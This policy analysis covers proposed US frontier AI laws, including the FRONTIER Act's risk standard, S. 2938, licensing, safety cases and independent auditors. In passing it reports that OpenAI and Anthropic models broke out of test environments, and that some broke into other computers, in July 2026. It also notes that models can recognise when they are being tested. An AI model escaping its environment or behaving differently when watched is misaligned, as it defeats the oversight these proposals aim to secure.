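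The senators did not agree on which dangers mattered most. Cruz spoke of biological and nuclear threats. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on his committee, also wanted the national laboratories to test whether models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks. She has since released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules because existing powers were adequate. Everett and Gold reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month, so the duty of care still has no legislative text.

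### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The July text defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

A model with $200 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss would pass a cost-benefit test. Its expected loss is 0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion, half the expected benefits. It would keep passing until the chance of that loss reached 2%.

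An assessor would rarely know the probability so precisely. If the evidence were consistent with anything from 0.1% to 5%, the expected loss would be between $10 billion and $500 billion, and the model could pass or fail depending on which estimate the assessor chose. The word "ensure" suggests that the assessor should favor the higher estimates, but the bill does not specify which to use.

The FRONTIER Act's standard can also be more lenient than reasonable care. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, reducing the expected loss by $50 billion. Skipping it would be careless under the negligence test, because it costs a fiftieth of the expected harm it prevents. But the model would already meet the Act's definition without it. Congress could fix this by also requiring any safeguard whose benefits clearly exceed its cost.

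Another weakness is that the test covers only one model at a time. Thirty models could each pass with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would then be 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%.

The result also depends heavily on how assessors value lives and which harms they count. US agencies typically value preventing one death at around $10 million. At that value, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and $200 billion in benefits would justify at most a 1 in 400,000 chance of that loss. A cost-benefit test that included extinction would therefore be quite strict, while one that included only cyberattacks and power failures would allow far more risk.

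The standard applies only to very large developers. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says each higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below it, so these companies would need both a published plan and an outside judgment that the plan is good enough. Other large developers would have to follow only their own plans and any minimum requirements the Under Secretary sets.

Even for the very large developers, the acceptable level is mostly a standard for the assessor to judge them against. The fines in section 5 cover failing to hire an assessor, cooperate with one or respond to its findings, but not failing to reach that level. If the failure posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could step in. But a model with serious, less immediate risks might stay on sale while the company and its assessor exchanged reports. The Under Secretary may be able to narrow this gap, since the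 bill calls for rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

### A numerical ceiling on risk

Stuart Russell wants a different kind of standard, under which a developer must show that the chance of catastrophe is below a fixed number. In interviews he has suggested capping the risk of human extinction at around one in 100 million a year. He compares this to nuclear power, where operators have to calculate the chance of a meltdown and show that it is tiny.

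A ceiling limits risk regardless of the benefits. If the government set the limit for a $10 trillion loss at one in 10,000, the model with a 1% chance of that loss would fail, even if its expected benefits rose from $200 billion to $2 trillion. Under this rule, a product's usefulness to other people can't justify imposing a large risk on someone who would never have bought it.

It is difficult to prove that a model meets the number. Nuclear engineers can combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup generators, observed over decades. A neural network has no comparable parts, and trials with volunteers are far too small to detect a risk of one in 100 million.

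Russell thinks this is the developer's problem, and that a company that can't show its system is safe shouldn't build it. His position is coherent, but for the most capable models it amounts to a ban until the science improves. It would be easier to defend for systems that might escape human control than for models whose worst plausible effect is a costly cyberattack. A government could set a ceiling on the risk of extinction and apply a cost-benefit test to smaller disasters.

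### Whether published plans change conduct

The laws that passed mostly copied what companies were already doing, so their effect is hard to see. It would show mainly at companies that had poor plans or would otherwise have dropped their plans when following them became inconvenient.

Most of the plans were weak when the laws arrived. In late 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded twelve companies' plans against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. Any of them could have scored 52% by adopting the best practices from the other plans. The grades cover only the written plans, and what the companies actually do may be better or worse.

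In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they kept their promises to the Biden administration. The average score was just over 50%, and the average for protecting model weights was 17%. The researchers could credit only what companies had made public, so a company with excellent but secret security would have scored badly.

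In May 2025, Anthropic applied precautionary protections to Claude Opus 4 under its published plan, though no law required them. By contrast, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on it, despite earlier promises about transparency.

Soon after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own plan required for a model with high cyber ability. OpenAI replied that the plan required them only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that this model could not. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Because of SB 53, the dispute was about a possible violation of state law rather than just a broken promise. That gives companies a reason to write their plans more carefully, and they may respond by making the plans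 clearer or by promising less.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both published safety plans, but the plans didn't prevent their models from breaking out of test environments in July 2026. Nobody knows how many more escapes there would have been without the plans. In their September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signers complained that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies were keeping their own commitments. A plan's effect on a company's conduct is very hard to study while the company controls most of the evidence, which is a large part of the case for outside audits.

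### Who should write the rules

In the same letter, the signers asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They argued that technology companies had repeatedly shown they couldn't be trusted to write the rules for their own products. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that sets itself a strict threshold may have to delay a model while a rival with a looser plan releases one, and both are complying with SB 53.

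Defenders of company-written plans reply that fixed rules quickly become outdated. A testing rule written in early 2024 would probably have focused on a chatbot's answers to single questions. It would have missed much of what matters in a model that works for days, uses other software and tries a problem thousands of times. Companies know their systems best and can revise a plan in a week. A federal agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and respond to them, and the FRONTIER Act would require that procedure for every regulation under it.

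This is a good argument for letting companies choose their methods, but a much weaker one for letting them choose how much risk everyone else must accept. A limit on the chance of a mass-casualty attack still applies when models learn to use new tools, even though the tests for it become obsolete. Legislators could set the acceptable risk in law and let developers propose how to meet it, much as they do for aircraft. The EU code goes partway toward this by requiring a company to defend its choice of acceptable risk to a regulator.

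The FRONTIER Act could go further through the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, which could include common thresholds so that a company no longer fell behind competitors by choosing a strict one. But the bill doesn't say how demanding the requirements must be, so an Under Secretary who disliked regulation could meet the deadline with rules that repeat section 4 almost word for word.

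## Testing and approval before release

A company that publishes a safety plan still decides whether to release its model. Some proposals also give the government a role before release. The possible requirements, from weakest to strongest, are a published report, advance notice, access for government testers, a compulsory test, and a license. Only a license, also called pre-release approval, keeps a model off the market until an official agrees.

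### From a report to a license

| Demand | Example | What follows from an alarming result |
|---|---|---|
| Published report | Great American AI Act draft | The company may still release the model |
| Advance notice | Registry in Sen. Mark Warner's July 2026 bill | Nothing, since registering involves no test |
| Access for testers | The same bill | The company gets advice it may ignore |
| Compulsory testing | S. 2938 | The company gets a formal report and may still release the model |
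| License | MONITOR Act | The company may not release the model |

The Great American AI Act draft would have required developers to publish a safety report before deploying a new frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bad publicity might persuade a company to wait, but the draft would have allowed it to release a model the same day it reported a serious danger.

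Warner's July bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would have companies register each frontier model with the National Institute of Standards and Technology before putting it on the market. This would give officials advance notice of a model, but the bill lists no power to refuse registration on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

The same bill would also require a company, at least 21 days before release, to give the National Security Agency (NSA) the model's weights and the software needed to run it, so that the government can test the model. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* contrasts this requirement with President Trump's Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary arrangement.

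After testing the model, the NSA would send the company guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions". The company could release the model on day 22 even if the NSA had warned that it helps design weapons, and the bill wouldn't force the company to withdraw it. A company that withheld access would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

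The bill's most useful provision may be the one that would let power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure test a new model against their own systems before its public release. Even if the NSA can't stop the release, the operators would have some time to fix the problems they find.

Proposals for compulsory testing differ on whether the government could block a model's release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, by Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, compares plans that OpenAI and Anthropic published in June. OpenAI's plan would require testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but would not let CAISI block a release. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail.

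OpenAI's plan also has a deadline, after which a company can release its model even if CAISI hasn't finished testing it. Suppose the deadline is 45 days and a thorough test takes 60. Under OpenAI's plan the company could release the model on day 46, whereas a licensing law would make it wait for approval. A shortage of staff at the agency would therefore delay releases under a licensing law, but under OpenAI's plan it could allow models to be released before they are thoroughly tested.

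In September 2026, Senate negotiators considered an approach in between. Stan reported that they wanted officials to have the power to block unsafe models. If releases could go ahead unless officials blocked them, a model that officials never examined would go on sale.

### The Energy Department's testing program

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program. The program would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only with Congress's approval.

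Testers would estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and a model deceiving its operators. It also covers serious damage to civil liberties and economic competition, which most frontier bills leave out.

The testers would have to try at least as hard as real attackers to trick models into ignoring their restrictions. The department would also arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations where feasible.

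A developer would have to hand over whatever the department needed for this work, including code, training data, model weights and details of the training process. Testers could use the weights to fine-tune away a model's refusals and see what a thief could do with a stolen copy. They could also check whether the training data contained the test questions.

Anyone who deployed a covered model without taking part and handing over these materials would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. If courts impose only the minimum, the fine seems unlikely to hurt the largest companies, because a company with $20 billion in annual sales takes in about $55 million a day. Biometric Update, however, considers the fine enough to hurt even them.

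S. 2938 does not set a test result that a model must achieve before release. If the department found that a model could guide a novice through making a weapon, it would send the developer a formal report of the finding and recommend ways to contain the danger, after which the developer could legally release the model.

The program's main purpose is to gather evidence for later laws. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including any licensing requirements, and update the recommendation every year. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

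Blumenthal had earlier favored going straight to licensing. At a Senate hearing transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*, he described a framework with a licensing regime and an independent oversight body. S. 2938 postpones the decision on licensing until officials have test results. Waiting is sensible if dangerous models are still some years away, but the first recommendations would come nearly a year after the bill passed, and Congress would still have to act on them.

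"Industry-led evaluations are not enough," Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in their September 2026 request for a vote, according to Solender.

### Warner's safety board and Cruz's objection

Warner's second bill, the AI Risk Management and Security Act, would go further than his July bill. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the new bill would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and the board could set enforceable technical standards and security controls.

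Those standards are the biggest change from July, when the NSA could offer only advice. If the board required every model to resist certain attacks on its safeguards, a company that released a model after it failed would be breaking the law. But Roll Call describes no general power to hold a model back after the 45 days, so a danger that no standard covered might not delay a release.

On 29 September 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. He said he had pared the bill down as far as possible. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies approaching enormous stock market listings would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

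Ted Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges", which could mean either courts or outside assessors. He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily.

His complaint about haste is reasonable, since unanimous consent skips the usual debate and amendments. His worry about concentrated authority also has some support from Warner and other Democrats. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators criticized the Trump administration's "haphazard" responses to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and its opaque standards for judging them (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A board inside the Commerce Department would be part of the same administration.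 Published standards and a right of appeal would limit the board's discretion without leaving the decision to companies.

Cruz said he was still working on his own bill with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, although those talks had stalled. Two days later, Warner promised to keep pushing for the AI safety bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

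### What researchers proposed

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) was the most detailed early discussion of licensing frontier models. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. One contributor, Sara Hooker, later criticized compute thresholds.

Anderljung and colleagues argue that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once people are using it, and that the model's abilities can spread quickly through theft, open release or copying. They conclude that regulators need safety standards, information about what companies are building, and a way to enforce the standards.

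Their standards would require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, test how well people can control it, and have outside experts examine it. The results would determine whether the developer releases the model freely, releases it with safeguards or withholds it. The developer would repeat the assessment if it learned something important after release.

A regulator could enforce these standards with fines after a violation, or require a license in advance. Anderljung and colleagues describe two kinds of license. A deployment license would let a company release a particular model widely once it showed it met the standards. A development license would apply earlier and could require the company to protect its models from theft, keep a register of incidents and assess risks before each new training run.

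They gave three reasons for licensing development: thieves can steal a model before its release, staff and paid testers often use it before then, and some companies may never release theirs because they want only the inventions it produces. But they thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest work and might be excessive for the models of 2023. They also warned that rules written too early could become rigid and outdated.

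Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), including Russell, Gillian Hadfield and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, went further in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. They wanted strict rules to take effect automatically when AI reached certain abilities, and to relax if progress slowed. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could then still agree on a law.

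Outside auditors would have access to a model, including its internal workings, from the start of its development, and could fine-tune it. For exceptionally capable models, governments would have to be ready to license development, halt it in response to worrying abilities, and require security that could withstand hackers working for a foreign state.

In his opening statement to the Senate on 25 July 2023, published as *AI Regulation*, Russell (2023) supported third-party testing and a new national agency. He also proposed a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, and a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people. Systems would be forbidden to break into other computers or copy themselves, and doing either would have to trigger a kill switch.

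The government would remove any system that broke the rules from the market, whether it had defamed someone or helped terrorists build a biological weapon. According to Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, Russell told the senators that it would be "no excuse" for developers to say their models have no notion of truth and can't reliably avoid such behavior.

Russell's rules would work like conditions on a license, and they are easier to explain to the public than a limit on expected deaths, but they vary greatly in severity. Every current chatbot can produce a false statement about a real person, so the rule against defamation would remove them all from the market. The rule against breaking into computers now looks better justified, because OpenAI's models did so in July 2026. Some of those models were unreleased, so removal from the market would not have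 affected them.

Bills have since taken up several of these ideas, usually in a weaker form:

| Proposal | Closest text | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Register frontier models | Warner's July bill | Covers only models going on the market |
| Give outside auditors deep access | S. 2938 | Gives it to the government, with independent assessors where feasible |
| License deployment | MONITOR Act | Little; government approval comes before release |
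| License development | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Required precautions before training, but no permission |
| Make developers justify the risk | EU code of practice | A regulator reviews the reasoning but need not approve the release |
| Kill switch | A House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | A person activates it; Russell listed behaviors that must trigger it |

### How a safety case works

Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to submit safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies already write them for aviation, medical devices and defense software.

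Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a model with expert knowledge of biology. The government lets a model add at most 0.002 expected mass-casualty attacks a year, or one every 500 years. The developer claims its model will stay within the limit if it runs only on the company's own servers with its safety filters on.

The developer then looks for ways the claim could be false. An attacker might get past the filters, or thieves might steal the weights and publish them without any filters. It needs an estimate for each:

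- Twenty people a year seriously try to misuse the model, the filters stop 95% of them, and the model's help raises each remaining person's chance of a successful attack by 1 in 1,000. That adds 20 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.001 attacks a year.
- If thieves published the weights, all twenty people could use them, which would add 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 attacks a year. With a 2% chance of theft, the expected addition is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.

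The total is about 0.0014, under the limit. The developer supports its figures with attacks on the filters, break-in tests of its servers, and trials with volunteers. It also lists later findings that would overturn the case, such as more misuse than it assumed.

Government reviewers then try to find flaws in the argument. If they get past the filters 10% of the time instead of 5%, the first figure doubles and the total rises to 0.0024, so the case fails. The developer can improve the filters, write a new case for selling only to vetted laboratories, or withhold the model.

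The figure of 1 in 1,000 is the hardest to support, because a volunteer trial can't measure such a small change. A developer of a weak model could avoid the problem by showing that the model has none of the relevant knowledge. Bengio and colleagues consider this an advantage of safety cases, since developers of less capable systems would find them fairly easy to write. A developer of a very capable model would have to rely much more on the model's safeguards and on expert judgment.

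### Who has to prove what

If the law lets a company release its model unless the government finds a problem, the company can release it while its safety is still in doubt. A law that required a safety case would instead make the company show that the model is safe enough before release. Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, while still unsure whether the model needed them. Under such a law, it would have had to resolve that doubt or show that the protections made the model safe enough either way.

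Bengio and colleagues put the burden on developers partly because tests can't reliably rule out a dangerous ability. They also point out that developers know their own systems, and doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise to do all the testing. *Affirmative safety* (2024) makes a similar case by comparing AI to other dangerous industries, where manufacturers have to show that they are keeping risks below an acceptable level.

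Governments would still need to set the limit, hire people who can find flaws in an argument, run some tests of their own, and hold companies liable if their claims later proved false. Without skilled reviewers, a safety case could become a long document that nobody seriously challenges.

### Drugs and aircraft

Anderljung and colleagues compare a deployment license to drug approval, because a company can sell a drug only after proper testing. They compare a development license to the rules for experimental aircraft. In the United States, the builder of an experimental plane needs a special certificate even for test flights and must follow restrictions on where and how the plane flies. They also cite federal rules that require laboratories holding dangerous germs to register, screen staff and accept inspections.

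These examples show that governments can require permission well before a product goes on sale, but the comparison with drugs fails in other respects. Regulators approve a drug for specific conditions and doses, while a frontier model may end up in thousands of products that its developer did not anticipate. A drug's molecule also stays the same after approval, whereas developers keep adjusting their models and customers connect them to new tools.

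Patients accept a drug's side effects in the hope of getting better, but an AI-assisted attack may harm people who never used the model. Models can also sometimes recognize that they are being tested, whereas a drug does not react to being in a trial. Bengio and colleagues list adversarial behavior, the ability to act autonomously, and the ability to cause irreversible damage among the ways AI differs from other dangerous technologies.

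Aircraft are a better model for catastrophic failures, but engineers understand aircraft far better than AI systems. Russell told the Senate that "analytic predictability" is as essential for AI as for an aircraft's autopilot. The term means that engineers can work out in advance how a system will behave, which nobody can do for today's large neural networks.

Drug regulators also keep collecting reports of harm after they approve a product, because trials miss rare effects. Daniel Ho of Stanford wants the same for AI, and told lawmakers that testing before deployment is "important, but it is not enough". Biometric Update notes that S. 2938 has no standing system for reporting incidents.

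### Objections to a license

If a company releases a model every 90 days, a 45-day license review would take up half the time between releases. The actual delay could be shorter, because the company can do its own final testing during the review. It can also keep using the model internally, so its research need not stop. Cruz's worry about competition with China is stronger for a license with no deadline, because a slow agency could delay a release long enough to erase an American company's entire lead.

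Another worry is that licensing protects dominant companies. Khan calls audits and compulsory evaluations a "tollbooth" that a startup reaches just as it enters the frontier. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller companies. But the delay may hurt startups more than the expense. A startup that has spent $2 billion on its first model can afford a safety case, but it has nothing else to sell while officials review the case. Fixed review periods would help such a company more than a subsidy.

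Making sure officials have enough expertise is a harder problem, because tests and safety cases are of little use if the reviewers can't understand them. Khan points out that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But they would need access to classified information, suitable computers and staff whom AI companies also want to hire. She also warns that a body that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable company it deals with.

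The most serious difficulty is the lack of agreement on what counts as a safe model. Khan finds no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, and even tests for cyber and weapons abilities are unsettled. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop the missing methods with the companies it tests.

One response is to gather evidence first, as S. 2938 would. Bengio and colleagues would instead make the developer bear the uncertainty, and they accept that extreme measures may be necessary if making AI safe remains too difficult. A license requirement could then amount to a ban on the most capable models, as could Russell's numerical ceiling on risk. A government could start by requiring licenses based on the dangers that testers understand best, such as hacking, and add other dangers as testing methods improve. But loss of control, the danger that worries Bengio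 and Hinton most, would probably be added last.

### Models that never reach the market

Requiring approval at release also leaves out models that a company uses only internally. S. 2938 defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deployment would not apply to them. The bill covers a company once it takes steps to begin a training run, so the Energy Department could demand the weights of an unreleased model and examine it, but could not stop the company from using it.

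A license required only at release could even widen the gap. A company that failed to get one might still use the model internally to write code for the next one, with no customers to notice when something went wrong. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2023, arguing that internal use blurs the line between development and deployment.

The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal deployment would fill part of the gap. The drafters will have to decide when internal deployment begins, because engineers constantly run unfinished versions of a model, and testing a model requires running it. One solution, borrowed from the rules for experimental aircraft, would be to let a company test a new model in a sealed environment under standing restrictions, but require approval before its staff use the model for ordinary work or give it internet access.

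## Independent audits

Suppose a company's safety plan lets it release any model that raises novices' scores on a weapons-planning exercise by less than a factor of five, and the company releases a new model that raises them by a factor of 2.5. An auditor who checks whether the company followed its plan will find nothing wrong, but an assessor who checks whether the plan keeps the company's models safe enough may object that the threshold is far too high.

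The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it is following its own plan. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to judge how well a company manages catastrophic risk.

### The yearly compliance audit

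The compliance auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to its systems, unredacted records and staff. It may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises without taking notes.

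The auditor then reports whether the company "substantially complied" with its plan and explains any material departures. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the plan have enough authority to carry it out. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

An audit like this would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about the meaning of a clause in OpenAI's plan. Outsiders could only read the clause, but an auditor could have looked at how OpenAI's staff interpreted it before the release.

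But an auditor can hardly check whether a company has kept a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards", so audits would give companies one more reason to write vague plans. The first audit may also cover little, because companies must publish their first plan and hire their first auditor by the same date. A company could do both on the same day, leaving the auditor almost no conduct to examine until the following year.

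### An IVO from application to lost license

The Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and give that official 180 days to write the licensing rules for IVOs. An applicant would submit a plan describing the tests and measures it would use, how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them, and how its methods would keep up with new models. It would also name its subcontractors and give the qualifications of the people doing the work.

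Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. The rules must require IVOs to disclose their funding and check their leaders and staff for conflicts of interest. The Under Secretary must also find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach the Act's acceptable level of risk mitigation. A model reaches that level when its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

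That second finding is very demanding. Khan found no agreed way to measure loss of control, so a strict official might have to reject every applicant, and a lenient one would license methods that can't do what the Act requires. The Under Secretary could take advice from expert panels on particular dangers, but the panels would have no agreed measure either.

Once a developer hires an IVO, the IVO can request unredacted records and access to systems and staff. The bill provides for "timely access upon request", while the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes access as available "at any time", which is slightly stronger. If the developer restricts access in a way that matters, the IVO must disclose this in its report. The IVO's work covers models the company uses only internally as well as those it sells.

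The IVO decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer has no formal chance to soften the findings first. If a report arrives on March 1, the developer has until March 15 to tell the IVO how it will respond to the recommended corrections. The IVO then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate. By March 31, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings along with the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted version of the report.

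If an IVO decides that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it must send a supplementary report within seven days. It must also refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a result or to check on a company after a critical safety incident.

An IVO loses its license if its plan turns out to be misleading, if it seriously departs from the plan, if its methods become obsolete, or if it is no longer independent of the industry. It also loses its license if models it verified fail to reach the acceptable level, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer didn't make. This exception is fair to an IVO whose client ignored its advice, but it also encourages IVOs to list every weakness they can think of, which could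 make the serious ones harder to notice.

Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the first IVO with spare capacity is licensed, but the Act sets no deadline for granting that license. If the rules took the full 180 days and the first license another six months, the duty would begin about two years after the law passed. If no applicant qualified, it would never begin. Congress would learn of a shortage from the Government Accountability Office's annual report on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

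IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the June draft would have given the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, partly to build and oversee the IVO program. The July bill puts the new Under Secretary in charge of the program without comparable funding, although judging an IVO's methods requires staff who could do the assessments themselves.

### The market in private regulators

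IVOs grew out of an idea by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Their paper *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. A regulator that failed to deliver the outcomes would lose its license.

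Judging private regulators by their results works for dangers that show up quickly in statistics. If a government capped injuries per million miles driven by self-driving cars, it could compare regulators after a year or two without understanding their methods in detail. Catastrophes are too rare for this. If the acceptable rate were one attack every 500 years, even an incompetent regulator could easily go decades without a disaster. The government therefore has to judge the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise that the market for private regulators was meant to supply.

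California's SB 813 was the first bill to apply the idea to AI, according to an April 2025 letter signed by Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Hadfield and published by Fathom. The private bodies were then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. They would have brought together independent experts, civil society leaders and industry leaders, and their standards would have been public. The FRONTIER Act is stricter about independence because its IVOs must prove they are separate from the industry.

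The letter doesn't explain the legal protections it promises to developers who join. Under the bill's 2025 text, a developer could rely on its certificate in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. How much this protects the developer depends on the certificate's legal effect. If it is a complete defense, someone injured by a certified model would lose even after proving that the developer ignored a clear warning. That proof could defeat the developer's protection if the certificate only creates a presumption of reasonable care.

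A strong liability shield would attract more developers to a voluntary scheme, but it would also give them more reason to choose a lenient certifier. The FRONTIER Act makes assessment compulsory for very large developers, so no such incentive is needed for them.

### Paying the assessor

The FRONTIER Act requires a very large developer to "retain" an IVO, so in practice the developer chooses and pays the IVO. The Act bans result-based fees only for compliance auditors and leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules. IVOs need the ban more than compliance auditors do, because an IVO's work involves more judgment and so leaves more room for leniency.

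If three IVOs shared the five or so top-tier companies, each would have one or two clients, and losing one would cost an IVO at least half its assessment income. The Act doesn't stop a developer from replacing its IVO after a harsh report. An IVO could respond to that pressure without lying, by giving its client the benefit of the doubt in close cases.

An IVO would also face little risk in court. The Act protects it from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except where its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed the Act and the government's guidance would not be liable as a matter of law. The Act's fines for breaches of the IVO provisions apply to developers, so an IVO's main risk is losing its license.

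IVOs probably need some protection from liability, because no small IVO could buy insurance against a trillion-dollar disaster. But Congress could cap an IVO's liability at a multiple of its fees, so a careless one would still risk losing money.

Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts in accounts that Andersen had approved. In response, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors' work. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. The inspectors found that the auditor had signed an opinion without enough evidence in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They pick many audits because they are risky,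 so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

The best experimental evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which the law required to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that under the usual system auditors reported only 7% of plants as exceeding the legal limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% exceeded it.

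For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Later they also paid more to auditors who reported accurately. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors.

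An audit of a model's catastrophic risk is harder to recheck than a chimney inspection, because nobody can measure that risk as directly. A second team could still rerun an IVO's tests and attack the same safeguards, and the Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments would allow this. Assigning evaluators and paying them from a levy on developers would be simple, because there are only about five companies to cover.

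Trahan released a summary of her revised bill on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department establish the system of evaluations. The bill could also require that regulator to assign the evaluators, so that a developer could no longer replace one for being too strict.

### How the states and Anthropic would do it

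SB 1047 would have required a yearly audit by an outside auditor with access to unredacted documents. The auditor would have checked whether the company met the bill's duties, including taking reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and so would have had to consider whether the company's precautions were good enough. The FRONTIER Act also requires a yearly audit, but the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own plan, because the act sets no standard of care.

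Massachusetts would require outside assessments more often than Illinois. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that the Senate text would have independent evaluators assess models for catastrophic risks every four months. Illinois requires a third-party safety audit once a year. A company that releases a model every 90 days would release about four between Illinois audits and one or two between Massachusetts evaluations.

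Anthropic supports the Massachusetts provisions, as do the safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project. OpenAI and Google oppose them. In letters to lawmakers, OpenAI suggested a rule closer to Illinois's and complained of "fragmented oversight" across the country. That concern is reasonable if a company would need separate assessors to produce similar reports for several states. States could reduce the duplication by accepting one another's evaluations, if they agreed on what an evaluation must cover.

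Anthropic has proposed weaker audit requirements in its draft federal bill. Hashim reports that the bill would require outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices, but would let the evaluators certify themselves. It sets no standards or licensing requirements for them, and the Commerce Department could never add any. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

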